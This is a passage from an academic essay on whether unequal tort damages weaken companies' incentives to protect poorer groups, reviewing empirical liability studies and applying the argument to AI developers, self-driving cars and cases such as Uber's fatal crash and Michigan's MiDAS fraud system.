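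People may also object to targeting that does not affect them personally. Kaplow and Shavell, who generally want tort law to focus on efficiency, have argued elsewhere that a preference for equality can count toward well-being, just as a taste for art or fine wine can. Avraham builds on this to argue that if enough people dislike a system that sends the worst buses to black girls, the benefit to society is smaller than the $500,000 that the bus company saves.

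Nobody has shown how to weigh a general dislike of unequal treatment against the cost of a safer bus. Some people may also want their own group to be safer than others. Avraham notes that the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin both argued for ignoring racist preferences. But someone who excludes these preferences because they are wrong is no longer just adding up what people want.

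Avraham also suggests that a general rule against targeting could do more good in the long run than deciding case by case. He imagines a company telling its drivers what to do if their brakes fail and they must hit one of two people. Telling them to always hit the black woman and spare the white man might reduce the company's costs, but the damage to trust between groups could outweigh the savings. This is plausible, but Avraham acknowledges that supporters of a rule against targeting would still need to show how it improves welfare.

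### Leaving redistribution to taxes

The last part of the efficiency defense is that the government can help poor people more cheaply through taxes and benefits than through damages. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, imagine rich people's yachts colliding with poor fishermen's small boats. Courts could help the fishermen by making yacht owners pay more than the harm they cause. But yacht owners would then spend too much on avoiding collisions, and the extra damages would reach only fishermen who had accidents.

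In their 1994 article, Kaplow and Shavell explain that a legal rule favoring the poor discourages work as much as an equivalent tax does, and that the waste at sea comes on top of that. Suppose high earners pay 30 percent of each extra dollar in tax, and the rule takes another 1 percent. They keep 69 cents, the same as if the government abolished the rule and raised the tax to 31 percent, so they have the same reason to work. But without the rule, nobody wastes money on excessive precautions, so there is more to share.

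Kaplow and Shavell accept some exceptions. If yachting takes up time that rich people would otherwise spend working, for instance, higher damages for yacht accidents might encourage them to work more. The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico has pointed to another. Some people find it harder than others to avoid accidents, and lower damages could help them. Kaplow and Shavell reply that neither exception consistently favors the poor. A rule that was lenient toward clumsy yacht owners, for example, would help some rich people.

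Kaplow and Shavell's main argument is persuasive against raising damages above the harm in order to help the poor, but it does not help a court determine how large the harm is. The formal model in their 1994 article assumes that an accident does the same harm to everyone, so the efficient award is the same for every victim. Their view that awards should often reflect income is a separate claim about what victims lose. If losing a leg is as bad for the girl on the bus as for the boy, awarding them the same amount is accurate compensation, not redistribution that should be left to the tax system.

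The argument also relies on a payment that may never be made. In the school bus example, the girl's family was better off with the ordinary driver because they received $1,600. Tort law does not require the company to pay them when it assigns them that driver, and a tax credit for low-income families would not depend on which driver they got. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that moving redistribution into the tax system would in practice benefit some people more than others, and that a few might lose. Avraham, who has written on this question with Kyle Logue and David Fortus, argues that real tax systems have their own failures, so redistribution through private law can sometimes work better. Kaplow and Shavell doubt that courts could redistribute much without legislators noticing, which is a reason not to expect too much redistribution from courts but does not show that poor people receive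 the money.

### Repairing the wrong and sharing the risk

Many legal scholars do not think tort law should aim at efficiency. One alternative is corrective justice, the idea that people who wrong others must repair the harm. On this view, an injured engineer receives more than an injured cleaner because the engineer has lost more income, and the court need not think the engineer matters more.

The case of a child is less clear. Avraham suggests that an injured child loses the capacity to earn, rather than a particular set of wages, and that courts should treat every child's capacity as equal because the child's future is not yet settled. Israel's Supreme Court reached a similar result in a case about an injured Arab girl. Justice Eliezer Rivlin later explained that compensation should restore the future the victim would have had, which may differ from the lives of earlier generations.

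Porat argues that corrective justice supports equal awards for adults as well. He thinks the injurer should pay for the same risk that made the conduct careless. If courts value rich and poor people equally when deciding how careful a driver should have been, they should do the same when they award damages. Coleman replies in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* that Porat has misunderstood negligence law, which has its own standard for how its parts should fit together. One can also defend the present practice by separating the wrong from its consequences, since two people can have an equal right not to be hit by a car even if one of them would lose more money.

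Corrective justice gives less guidance about the bus company's schedule because it mainly concerns what one person owes another after an injury. Distributive justice concerns how a society divides benefits and burdens among its members, so it applies to the schedule directly. Avraham describes three versions. In one, society should spread losses widely, since many small losses are easier to bear than one large one. In another, those who benefit from a risky activity should bear its costs, even if they were careful. In the most egalitarian version, how careful people must be depends partly on how well off they are, so a rich driver owes more care than a poor one.

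All three count against sending the worst buses to children who are already disadvantaged, but not all of them require equal awards. Someone who mainly wants to spread losses could still give the engineer more than the cleaner, because the engineer's loss is larger. Porat thinks distributive justice requires equal protection. In his view, existing law is a compromise in which courts set one standard of care for everyone out of concern for equality, and award more to high earners because they also care about efficiency.

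### How much of the efficiency defense survives

Precautions should match the losses they prevent, and this principle supports paying for lost income as well as for everything else a victim loses. Poorer people would usually pay less for safety, but that reflects how much money they have and is a poor guide to how much they would lose, especially when they are strangers to the company and would not be paying for the precaution. The tax argument is a good reason not to set damages above the harm, but it does not imply that the harm is smaller when the victim is poor.

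The efficiency argument supports only awards that reflect the income victims would actually have earned, where a company can foresee differences in income. It is stronger for an adult with a steady job than for a child, whose future earnings a court must guess from statistics. It does not justify capping payments for pain, which victims suffer whatever they earn, or leaving injured people with nothing because no lawyer will take their case.

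Low recovery rates would be a problem even if the efficiency defense were right about income. If each injury to group B in the opening example did only $600,000 of harm, the $4 million fix would still be worthwhile because it would prevent $6 million of harm. But the company would refuse to make it, because only one in ten victims would recover anything.

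## Whether injurers take less care when liability is lower

The third step of the argument is that companies respond to expected liability in deciding how careful to be. Most researchers have tested this by checking whether, after some states changed their liability laws, injuries there rose or fell more than in other states. Comparing companies that pay a lot in damages with companies that pay little cannot test it, because dangerous companies also attract more lawsuits. Much of the evidence concerns doctors and hospitals, partly because so many states have changed their malpractice laws.

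### Hospitals after damages caps

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped noneconomic damages. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, examined whether hospital patients were less safe afterwards. They used Patient Safety Indicators, which a federal health agency developed to count avoidable injuries in hospital billing records. They took the change in injuries in the five states and subtracted the change over the same years in states without new caps, which removes the effect of anything that affected hospitals nationwide, such as a new surgical technique.

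An early version of the study found that avoidable injuries rose by 10 to 15 percent relative to 26 comparison states, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom's 2015 review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship. The increase came gradually, which could explain why earlier researchers who looked only at the first years after a cap found little. Deaths did not noticeably increase, and Zabinski and Black suggested that hospitals made more mistakes but usually not fatal ones.

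Billing records miss many injuries, and the five states all acted within three years of each other. Zabinski and Black conceded that some other change in health care or regulation in those states might be the real cause. Engstrom also found the result somewhat surprising. Few injured patients sue, and insurance pays most of what doctors owe, so one would not expect a cap to change doctors' behavior much.

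Frakes and Jena (2015), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, did not find that capping damages made medical care worse. They used national surveys covering 1977 to 2008 to measure deaths in hospital from conditions such as heart attacks, hospital admissions that good outpatient care would have avoided, cancer screening, and injuries to mothers during childbirth. The estimated effect of a cap on each measure was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Studies of childbirth that they cite disagree with each other. One found more preventable complications after states adopted caps, while another found more complications after some other limits on liability but not after caps.

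Frakes and Jena then studied changes to the standard that doctors are held to. Courts generally judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do. Many states used to compare a doctor only with others in the same area, and about 16 switched to a national standard during the study period. Quality rose substantially where local care had been worse than the national norm and the switch required doctors to do better. It did not fall where local care had been better, even though the switch allowed doctors to do worse. Frakes and Jena compare changing the standard to changing a speed limit, and capping damages to reducing the fine for speeding.

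If they are right, what the law requires affects care more than how much a violation costs. That would weaken the case that unequal awards lead to unequal care, because courts officially require the same care toward rich and poor. But doctors under either standard could still expect some patients to sue. The study does not show that a standard would work equally well for people who rarely sue.

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between the risk of liability and the quality of care. Among 12 that used measures such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, seven found no link and five found one in some of their analyses. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same journal, objected that the review had combined studies of legal changes, some of them subtle,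 with studies of claims and insurance premiums. This may have made a real effect harder to see. The editorial also noted that doctors know little about the law in their own states, so they may not notice when it changes.

### Patients who cannot sue

A cap limits how much a patient can recover, but some patients in the American military health system have had no right to sue at all. During the years studied in *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber 2019), active-duty service members could not sue over careless treatment at military hospitals. Their relatives and military retirees could sue over treatment at the same hospitals, and all three groups could sue over careless treatment at civilian hospitals.

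Frakes and Gruber used records from 2003 to 2013 on nearly 12 million people whom the system covered. Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways, so the researchers measured those differences using service members' relatives, who could always sue. Suppose, with invented figures, that service members received 7 percent less care at military hospitals than at civilian ones, and relatives received 2 percent less. The 2 percent would reflect general differences between the hospitals, and the remaining 5 percentage points would reflect service members' inability to sue. The researchers also studied what happened when the military closed hospitals on some bases, which moved many service members to places where they could sue.

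Both methods produced an estimate of about 5 percent. Patients who could not sue also had 22 percent less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the study. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital, although the results could not rule out some harm.

This case is closer to the opening example of groups A and B than the studies of caps are, because the same hospitals treated patients who could sue and patients who could not. The hospitals gave more tests to patients who could sue, but this practice, known as defensive medicine, seems to have protected doctors from lawsuits more than it protected patients from illness. So people without legal rights can receive less care, meaning fewer services, without being in more danger.

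Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. More doctors in the military system than outside it are on salaries and gain nothing from ordering an extra test. Doctors who earn a fee for each test might respond differently to the threat of a lawsuit. Active-duty patients are also healthier than most people, and missing a test might do more harm to someone old or frail.

### Nursing homes

Most nursing-home residents are old and have no earnings to lose, but the homes are still sued often. Studdert, Spittal and Mello (2011) studied claims against 1,465 American nursing homes between 1998 and 2006. The homes belonged to five large chains and each averaged one claim every two years, mostly over injuries such as falls and bedsores, according to HealthDay's *Lawsuits Aren't Improving Nursing Home Care*. The trade publication McKnight's reports that 61 percent of the claims led to payments,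 averaging $199,794.

The homes with the best inspection records had a 40 percent chance of facing a lawsuit in a given year, compared with 47 percent for the homes with the worst. At the average payment, and assuming one claim in each year a home is sued, that difference is worth about $8,500 a year. This would not pay for much extra staff, so even a home that cared only about its costs would have little reason to improve, although it might expect to pay tens of thousands of dollars a year in damages. Liability deters carelessness only if it falls when a company becomes more careful, and for these homes it barely fell.

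A second study, *Does litigation increase or decrease health care quality* (Stevenson, Spittal and Studdert, 2013), tested whether lawsuits led to better care. It compared 1,514 nursing homes' recent litigation costs with nine later measures of quality, using claims from 1998 to 2010. Homes that had paid more tended to provide slightly worse care afterwards. When payments doubled, bedsores rose by 2.2 percent and violations found by inspectors by 1.1 percent. Most of the associations were too weak to distinguish from chance. Perhaps the lawsuits took money the homes would have spent on staff, or perhaps homes that were already getting worse were sued more.

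Neither study shows what would happen without liability. Even the best homes had a substantial chance of being sued, and that risk may have made every home more careful.

### Accidental deaths in general

Outside medicine, one study's result goes against the usual theory. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, estimated that limits on liability between 1981 and 2000 led to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths. They compared death rates across states and years, excluding road accidents, and adjusted for income, unemployment, age, race, alcohol consumption and the supply of hospital beds.

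Rubin and Shepherd give several reasons why less liability might save lives. Many defendants sell things that make people safer, such as medicines, protective equipment and emergency care. If liability makes these more expensive or drives some suppliers away, more people may die. Victims who expect less compensation may also be more careful. Rubin and Shepherd could not tell which explanation was right. They cite research that found more emergency doctors in states that had limited malpractice liability, but the Texas researchers discussed earlier found no gain in access to doctors after the 2003 cap. Lower prices are a less likely explanation because manufacturers usually set a medicine's price for the whole country, and one state's law would hardly affect it.

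The estimates also depend heavily on what is assumed about trends in each state. Accident rates might already have been falling faster in the states that limited liability. Rubin and Shepherd checked for this by allowing each state its own long-term trend. The table gives the estimated change in the death rate with and without this adjustment.

| Change in the law | Main estimate | With state trends |
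|---|---|---|
| Cap on noneconomic damages | −3.5% | −2.2% |
| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Less interest on damages before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Subtracting the victim's insurance payments from the award | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Telling jurors about the victim's insurance payments | +2.4% | −1.2% |

With the adjustment, only two estimates are statistically significant. One is the fall in deaths after caps, which is significant only by a lenient test. The other is the increase in deaths after states let injurers subtract what the victim's own insurance had paid. That change can leave an injurer with nothing to pay, so the increase is consistent with the idea that injurers take less care when they don't have to pay. The effect of limits on product liability, which account for the largest part of the 24,000, disappears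 with the adjustment.

Many of the deaths also have no obvious connection to a lawsuit. Falls, poisonings and drownings made up about half of them, and only 6 percent were due to medical care or drugs.

The same two researchers found a different pattern for road deaths. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006) estimated that the limits on liability had caused about 7,500 additional deaths. Requiring stricter proof for punitive damages was associated with fewer deaths off the road but more on it, and subtracting insurance payments from damages was associated with the reverse. The reason is unclear, and the conflict makes both sets of estimates less convincing.

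Researchers have also studied road accidents in places that replaced lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault insurance, under which drivers' own insurers compensate them whoever caused the crash. Some found that deaths rose markedly after New Zealand and Quebec did this, while others, using data from American states, found no effect. Engstrom still regards the question as open despite nearly a dozen studies.

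Reducing one company's liability can also increase another's. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole award from any one company at fault. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell when states limited this rule. They think companies became more careful. One possible reason is that a company with little money can no longer leave a richer one to pay for its share of the harm. Rubin and Shepherd found more road deaths after the same reform and no clear effect on other accidental deaths, so the rule's effect on safety is uncertain.

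### Women, children and the elderly

Average effects can hide differences between groups. In a later article, *The Demographics of Tort Reform*, Rubin and Shepherd used state data from 1980 to 2000 to ask whether limits on malpractice liability had changed accidental death rates more for some people than for others.

They expected that lower liability might make doctors less careful but might also lead more doctors to practice in the state. If caps and similar laws reduce women's, children's and older people's awards by the largest proportion, doctors would have the most reason to become less careful with these patients, while the extra doctors could benefit everyone. The results fitted this prediction. Women, children and the elderly benefited less from the combined reforms than men and middle-aged people did, and may even have been worse off.

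Shepherd's *Tort Reforms' Winners and Losers* similarly found that women's death rates rose with the reforms. Two of the reforms were associated with higher death rates overall. Deaths also rose in neighboring states without reforms, which Shepherd attributes to doctors moving across the border. If so, comparing states exaggerates the benefits of reform, because some of the deaths avoided in one state occur in a neighboring state instead.

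These two articles most directly support the idea that lower awards for a group lead to less protection for it. But neither has data on how careful doctors were with different patients. Women and children see different specialists from middle-aged men, and a law might affect obstetricians or pediatricians more than heart surgeons. Death rates could then diverge even if each doctor treated every patient alike. Both articles also rely on the same kind of comparison between states, over some of the same years, as the fragile estimate of 24,000 lives.

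### DuPont's decision in 1984

A company deciding where and how to operate has more time to compare costs than a doctor treating a patient. Outsiders seldom see how companies make such decisions, but lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont revealed thousands of its internal documents. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses these documents to work out what one precaution would have cost and saved.

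DuPont made Teflon with a toxic chemical called PFOA. From 1951 to 2013 it released PFOA into the air, the ground and the drinking water of nearby communities. By 1984 people at DuPont knew that the chemical was toxic, built up in human blood and did not break down in the environment. That year they also learned that it had reached local water supplies. Executives considered giving up PFOA, continuing to use it but incinerating the waste, or continuing without incineration. They chose the last option and doubled production.

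Shapira and Zingales converted the costs and benefits to their value in 1984:

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from using PFOA | $1.1 billion |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to local people's health without it | $369 million |
| Legal penalties and settlements DuPont later paid | about $100 million |

The incinerator was clearly worth buying for society, even though the figure for harm counts only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived in the most exposed areas and leaves out environmental damage. The figure values each death at $3.6 million, regardless of the victim's income.

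DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion, including $670 million in 2017 to settle 3,500 lawsuits. But the payments came so late that they mattered little in 1984. Shapira and Zingales discount them at 9.8 percent a year, the return on safe government bills at the time. At that rate, the $670 million was worth about $31 million in 1984, and about $474 million in costs from 2005 settlements was worth about $66 million. A company that expected to pay $100 million if caught would save money by buying the $18.8 million incinerator only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 19 percent. If it had expected to pay for the full $369 million of harm, a chance of about 5 percent would have been enough to justify buying it.

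Shapira and Zingales doubt that anyone at DuPont thought the chance was as high as 19 percent, because it took several unlikely events to expose the company. Chemical companies were hiding many risks in those years. When the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties in 1991 to companies that came forward, it received 11,000 overdue reports of chemical risks, four times as many as in the previous 15 years.

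The case shows that harming people can be profitable even for a company that later pays a billion dollars. It is weaker evidence of how DuPont's executives reasoned. They called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so they were thinking about liability. But the documents contain no calculation like the one above and do not clearly show that senior managers consciously chose to harm anyone. The researchers picked DuPont because its good reputation made it an unlikely offender, so the case cannot show how common such decisions are.

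DuPont protected some people more than others. After a study raised concerns about birth defects, it removed all women of childbearing age from the PFOA unit, and it set strict exposure limits for its workers. The record of the 1984 meeting contains no mention of limits for the neighbors. DuPont may have treated the groups differently partly because workers' illnesses were easier to trace to the company, or because it felt more responsible for its own staff. Nothing suggests that it compared what courts would award each group.

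### Where hazardous-waste companies expand

Research on hazardous waste has found a real pattern similar to Avraham's example of a factory that moves to a black neighborhood to reduce its liability. *Testing for environmental racism* (Hamilton, 1995) examined where American waste companies planned to expand their facilities between 1987 and 1992. In the zip codes they chose, an average of 25 percent of residents were not white, compared with 18 percent in areas with no net expansion.

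Hamilton tested three explanations for the companies' choices. Companies or politicians might discriminate deliberately. Residents with lower incomes or less education might be willing to pay less for a clean environment. Or companies might avoid places where residents would organize against them, since protests, hearings and political pressure can make a site more expensive. The last explanation fitted best. Mohai and Saha later also concluded that companies followed a "path of least resistance", but they gave racial discrimination as part of the explanation, according to DeSmog's *Minority And Low-Income Communities Are Targeted For Hazardous Waste Sites, Research Confirms*.

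Unequal exposure to pollution does not show that unequal damages caused it. The companies Hamilton studied seem to have responded to the cost of opposition before a facility expanded, rather than to the damages a court might award years later. Communities that organize well may also be more likely to sue, so the two costs are hard to separate. Still, the study supports one part of the argument, that companies can put risk where it will cost them least.

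### A direct test in China

The best test would be a law that changed the damages for injuring one group and left them the same for others. China has made such a change. Its courts used to base compensation for a death on average urban income if the victim was from a city and average rural income if the victim was from the countryside. Urban incomes were more than twice as high, so a rural victim's family could receive less than half as much after the same accident. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told courts to use the urban figure for everyone, which some provinces had already tried.

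If injurers take more care when they owe more for a death, fatal accidents should have fallen for rural people relative to city people, starting in the provinces that acted early. A researcher would have to allow for the pandemic, which disrupted travel in 2022, and for compulsory car insurance, which pays part of each award. The effect should also be larger where injurers can predict who will be hurt. It should therefore be larger for trucking companies, which know which of their routes run through villages, than for drivers who cannot tell where a pedestrian is registered.

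### What weakens the threat of damages, and what replaces it

Insurance is probably the main reason that damages affect doctors so little. Most doctors carry it, and insurers do not usually raise a doctor's premium after a claim, so careless and careful doctors in the same specialty pay similar premiums. A lawsuit still takes up a doctor's time, causes distress and perhaps harms the doctor's reputation, and insurance does not cover these losses. Frakes and Jena suggest that a cap on damages might affect doctors mainly by reducing the number of lawsuits. If so, doctors have less reason to take care with a patient who would never sue than with one who would sue and win a small award.

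Doctors also want to avoid harming their patients, and their training and colleagues encourage this regardless of the law. These motives could protect people with low expected damages as much as anyone else. Liability may even interfere with them. Many experts believe that doctors who fear lawsuits hide their mistakes, which keeps hospitals from learning how to prevent them.

Even when liability is low, manufacturers may take care to avoid losing customers. Frakes and Jena cite a 2010 review by Polinsky and Shavell, which found no convincing evidence that liability had made products safer than market forces alone would have. But customers can respond only to harm they know about, and people who live near a factory may not be its customers. DuPont had an excellent reputation while it was polluting. When the news came out decades later, the executives of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped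 press coverage. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation is best at deterring harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain.

Regulators can require a precaution without waiting for anyone to sue, but in this case they did little. The main federal law on toxic chemicals exempted those already in use in 1976, including PFOA, and relied on companies to report what they knew. DuPont hired former regulators, and its first penalty, in 1997, was a state fine of $200,000. Lawsuits, reputation and regulation were all weak because DuPont knew far more about the chemical than anyone else did. When a company knows that much more than others, the people exposed cannot count on one of the three to make up for the failure of another.

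### Effects on innovation

Liability can also affect which products companies develop. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) that laws limiting health-care providers' liability led to fewer patents for medical devices. The effect was strongest in fields where doctors face the most malpractice claims. A likely reason is that doctors who worry about lawsuits will pay for devices that make mistakes less likely, so lowering their liability reduces demand for those devices.

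Their later study of medical implants found the opposite effect. When liability risk rose sharply for the companies that supplied plastics for implants, inventors patented fewer implants. A supplier may decide that a small market isn't worth the risk of a large lawsuit. So greater liability can encourage safer technology when its buyers are liable, but it can also discourage useful products if suppliers of materials face the risk. Neither finding shows whether companies develop fewer safety features for people whose injuries would cost them less in damages.

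### How large the response is

Injurers respond to liability, but the effect on safety appears modest in medicine. Malpractice payouts fell by nearly 80 percent in Texas, one of the five states that Zabinski and Black studied. If avoidable injuries rose by 10 to 15 percent, doctors and hospitals kept most of their precautions despite losing most of their financial incentive to take them. That estimate is high compared with most studies of medical liability, which find no effect on quality. DuPont's choice suggests that a company without a doctor's insurance and professional norms might respond more strongly, but one case is not enough to estimate the difference.

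Researchers know much less about differences between victims. The military study compared people who could sue with people who could not, and found that those who could not sue were tested less but had no worse health. The studies of women, children and the elderly found differences in deaths but did not measure the precautions that might explain them. To test the argument directly, researchers would need to know what precautions a company took for people with high and low expected damages, and how many in each group it injured.

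## When AI developers have weaker reasons to protect some groups

The fourth step of the argument is that AI developers can foresee which people their systems will harm, and can influence it. A developer has weaker reasons to protect a group if three conditions hold:

- It can foresee, at least roughly, whom its system will harm.
- It can take more care with some groups than with others, or can choose which groups face the risk.
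- It expects to pay less for injuries to some of these groups.

A developer can meet the first condition without knowing anyone's income. A company that sells software to welfare agencies knows that most of the people it affects will be short of money, and a company that sells software to nursing homes knows that most will be old. The developer of a general-purpose model knows much less about the people affected, because other companies build products on the model and choose the customers.

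Those deployers often know exactly who is at risk. A hospital can decide which patients a diagnostic program will assess, while the developer decides how thoroughly to test the program. Each compares its own costs with its own share of the liability. If injured patients sue only the hospital, the developer may expect to pay almost nothing, whether the patients are rich or poor, unless it has agreed by contract to reimburse the hospital.

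The third condition depends on what the developer believes. Courts have decided few cases about injuries from AI, so a developer might use figures from other kinds of accidents or assume that some people never sue.

### When one fix protects everyone

In the opening example, the company could fix its medical adviser separately for groups A and B, but software fixes often aren't separate for each group. A safer bus protects only the children it can carry, while a company can send a corrected program to every user at almost no extra cost. If a single $4 million fix protected both groups, protecting A would be reason enough for the company to make it, and B would benefit too.

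This is the main objection to the fourth step, and it probably covers many ordinary software errors. But it works only if enough of the people at risk are expensive to injure. Each injury in A costs the company an average of $800,000 (40 percent of $2 million), and each injury in B costs $60,000 (10 percent of $600,000). Suppose the flaw will injure ten people in B and the number in A varies:

| Injuries in A | Injuries in B | Expected liability | Does a shared $4 million fix pay? |
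|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $0.6 million | No |
| 4 | 10 | $3.8 million | No |
| 5 | 10 | $4.6 million | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | $8.6 million | Yes |

If deployers use a program only on people like those in group B, the prospect of paying damages to people in group A gives the developer no reason to make that program safer. Systems for welfare offices, prisons and public clinics come closest to this case.

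A shared product can also have errors that affect only one group. Suppose the adviser misunderstands symptoms described in A's language or B's. The company spends $4 million to correct the error in A's language and could correct it in B's for another $1 million. That would prevent $20 million of harm but save the company only $0.6 million, which is less than the extra cost, so the company stops after A's language even though most of the work is done.

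A's ability to sue can make B less safe when a change protects A at B's expense. If adjusting one setting would prevent one injury in A but cause 13 more in B, the company would still save money by making the change, because the 13 injuries would cost it $780,000, less than the one in A.

The shared fix also comes too late for the people whose injuries reveal the flaw. Suppose a new system will injure ten people before the company finds and fixes the flaw for everyone. Trying the system first on A would cost the company $8 million, compared with $0.6 million for B. The company saves $7.4 million by starting with B, and A receives the corrected version.

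### Cars that minimize liability

Self-driving cars raise the same issue within a single accident, because programmers must decide in advance what a car will do when it cannot avoid hurting someone. Casey (2017) argues in *Amoral Machines* that the law will influence these decisions more than philosophers' debates about the right answer, because profit-maximizing companies will program their cars to limit what they have to pay in damages.

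In Casey's example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road, and the car must either hit them or swerve and overturn, injuring its passenger. The moral problem is the same under any liability rule, but the cheaper choice for the company is not. If the company is strictly liable for every injury, swerving is cheaper because the company pays one person instead of five. If the law denies compensation to anyone whose own carelessness contributed to the accident, hitting the teenagers is cheaper because the company owes them nothing but would have to compensate the passenger.

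Casey assumes that a company would pay about the same for each victim. Unequal awards would change the answer again. If the passenger were a surgeon who would receive $5 million and the five teenagers would receive $800,000 each, even a strictly liable company would save $1 million by hitting the teenagers instead of harming the surgeon.

Casey has little evidence that companies reason this way. One example is Tesla, which programmed its Autopilot to follow the speed limit on some roads instead of working out the morally best speed. Tesla was following a legal rule there, not comparing what different victims would cost it. Casey also cites a Mercedes executive who said in 2016 that the company's cars would save the people inside even at the expense of pedestrians. After a public outcry, Mercedes insisted that the press had misquoted him. Casey acknowledges that media backlash is a complication,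 but replies that a company that allows for it is still only counting its costs. Those costs could easily change whom the company chooses to protect, though, since a jury would probably add heavy punitive damages if it learned that a company had programmed its cars to spare the rich.

A car also cannot detect how much a pedestrian earns, but it can detect its own location and whether someone is crossing at a crosswalk. A company could therefore more realistically save money by varying how cautiously its cars drive from place to place.

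Judges may hold makers of self-driving cars liable for more than Casey's examples assume. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 967 trial judges descriptions of accidents. The judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one in identical circumstances, and treated identical injuries as more serious when the self-driving vehicle caused them. This tendency should make developers more careful, but it would not necessarily close the gap between groups. If it doubled every payment in the opening example, expected liability for B would still be $1.2 million, too little to justify a separate $4 million fix.

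### Four cases

Four sets of events show how much of this reasoning holds in practice. In two of them, the same company developed and deployed the system.

| Case | People harmed | Developer | Deployer | Known payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car | A pedestrian | Uber | Uber | Confidential settlement |
| Michigan's fraud system | Up to 40,000 benefit claimants | Private vendors | State agency | $180,000 from vendors, $20 million from the state |
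| nH Predict | Elderly patients (alleged) | naviHealth | UnitedHealth's insurance business | None |
| Chatbots | Users, including minors (mostly alleged) | Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta | The same companies | Confidential settlements in the Character.AI suits |

### The pedestrian killed by an Uber test car

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. News reports described her as homeless, so a court might have estimated her lost earnings as very low. Uber had developed the driving software and was testing it with its own employee behind the wheel.

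The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board also found that the employee had been looking at a phone, and it criticized Uber's safety culture.

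Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber stopped testing everywhere after the crash and ended its Arizona program. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later, with two employees in each car, and sold the self-driving business in 2020.

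The flaw resembles what Casey's second rule would encourage, since pedestrians who cross illegally may recover less. But Arizona only reduces their damages in proportion to their fault, and nothing in the public record suggests that Uber neglected these pedestrians because their claims would cost less. The software was equally dangerous to anyone crossing at that spot, whatever their income.

Uber's choice of state does not fit the theory well either. It moved its test cars to Arizona in December 2016 after California revoked their registrations because Uber had refused to get a testing permit. Arizona required no such permit, but its constitution forbids the legislature from limiting damages for injury or death. A company trying to pay less in damages would have had reason to go elsewhere, so lighter regulation better explains the move.

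Uber also halted a whole research program, a far more expensive response than the expected award for one person with low earnings would explain. The crash threatened the company's permission to test and the public's willingness to ride in its cars.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) made decisions only about people who had claimed unemployment benefits, so no other group of users could help pay for making it accurate. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) traces the system to the recession that began in 2007. Unemployment in the state reached 15.3 percent, and by 2010 the unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. State auditors found that the agency had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency hired private companies to build MiDAS to check eligibility and detect fraud.

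MiDAS began deciding fraud cases automatically in October 2013. Michigan acknowledged that 93 percent of the findings no person reviewed were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. By August 2015, there had been about 50,000 fraud findings, and the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of them were false. The state took paychecks, tax refunds and other assets from people it had wrongly accused, as the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) acknowledges.

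Victims sued the deployer and the developers separately. Those who sued the agency in 2015 litigated for years before the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could seek money from it, according to *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022), published by SBAM, a business association. The legislature then set aside $20 million for a settlement, and a judge gave final approval 15 months after the state agreed to it, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

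Four claimants sued the contractors, FAST and CSG, in federal court. They settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both companies' lawyers said they would have won at trial, and FAST's lawyers said the claimants had conceded that the company was not responsible for any of the harm.

As many as 40,000 people may have faced false accusations. Divided among that many people, the state's $20 million comes to $500 each, and the vendors' $180,000 comes to $4.50 each. These figures exclude legal costs and the benefits and penalties that the state refunded. If a better system would have cost the vendors even $5 more per wrongly accused person, avoiding payments of this size would not have covered the extra cost.

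Still, a low payment by a developer is a problem only if the developer was at fault. No court decided whether FAST or CSG was at fault. The state admitted that it had failed to have a person check the computer's conclusions, which was a decision about deployment. Reviewing each finding would have taken staff time and reduced the penalties the agency collected, while the legislature paid for the settlement years later. Even large damages may do little to deter officials who don't pay them from their own budgets.

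The victims also differed from the poorest people in the argument. Because unemployment insurance is for people who have lost jobs, they had worked recently and had earnings records. Their claims were worth little mainly because they had lost modest sums and had to overcome the state's legal defenses. The case therefore supports the part of the argument about recovery rates more than the part about lost earnings.

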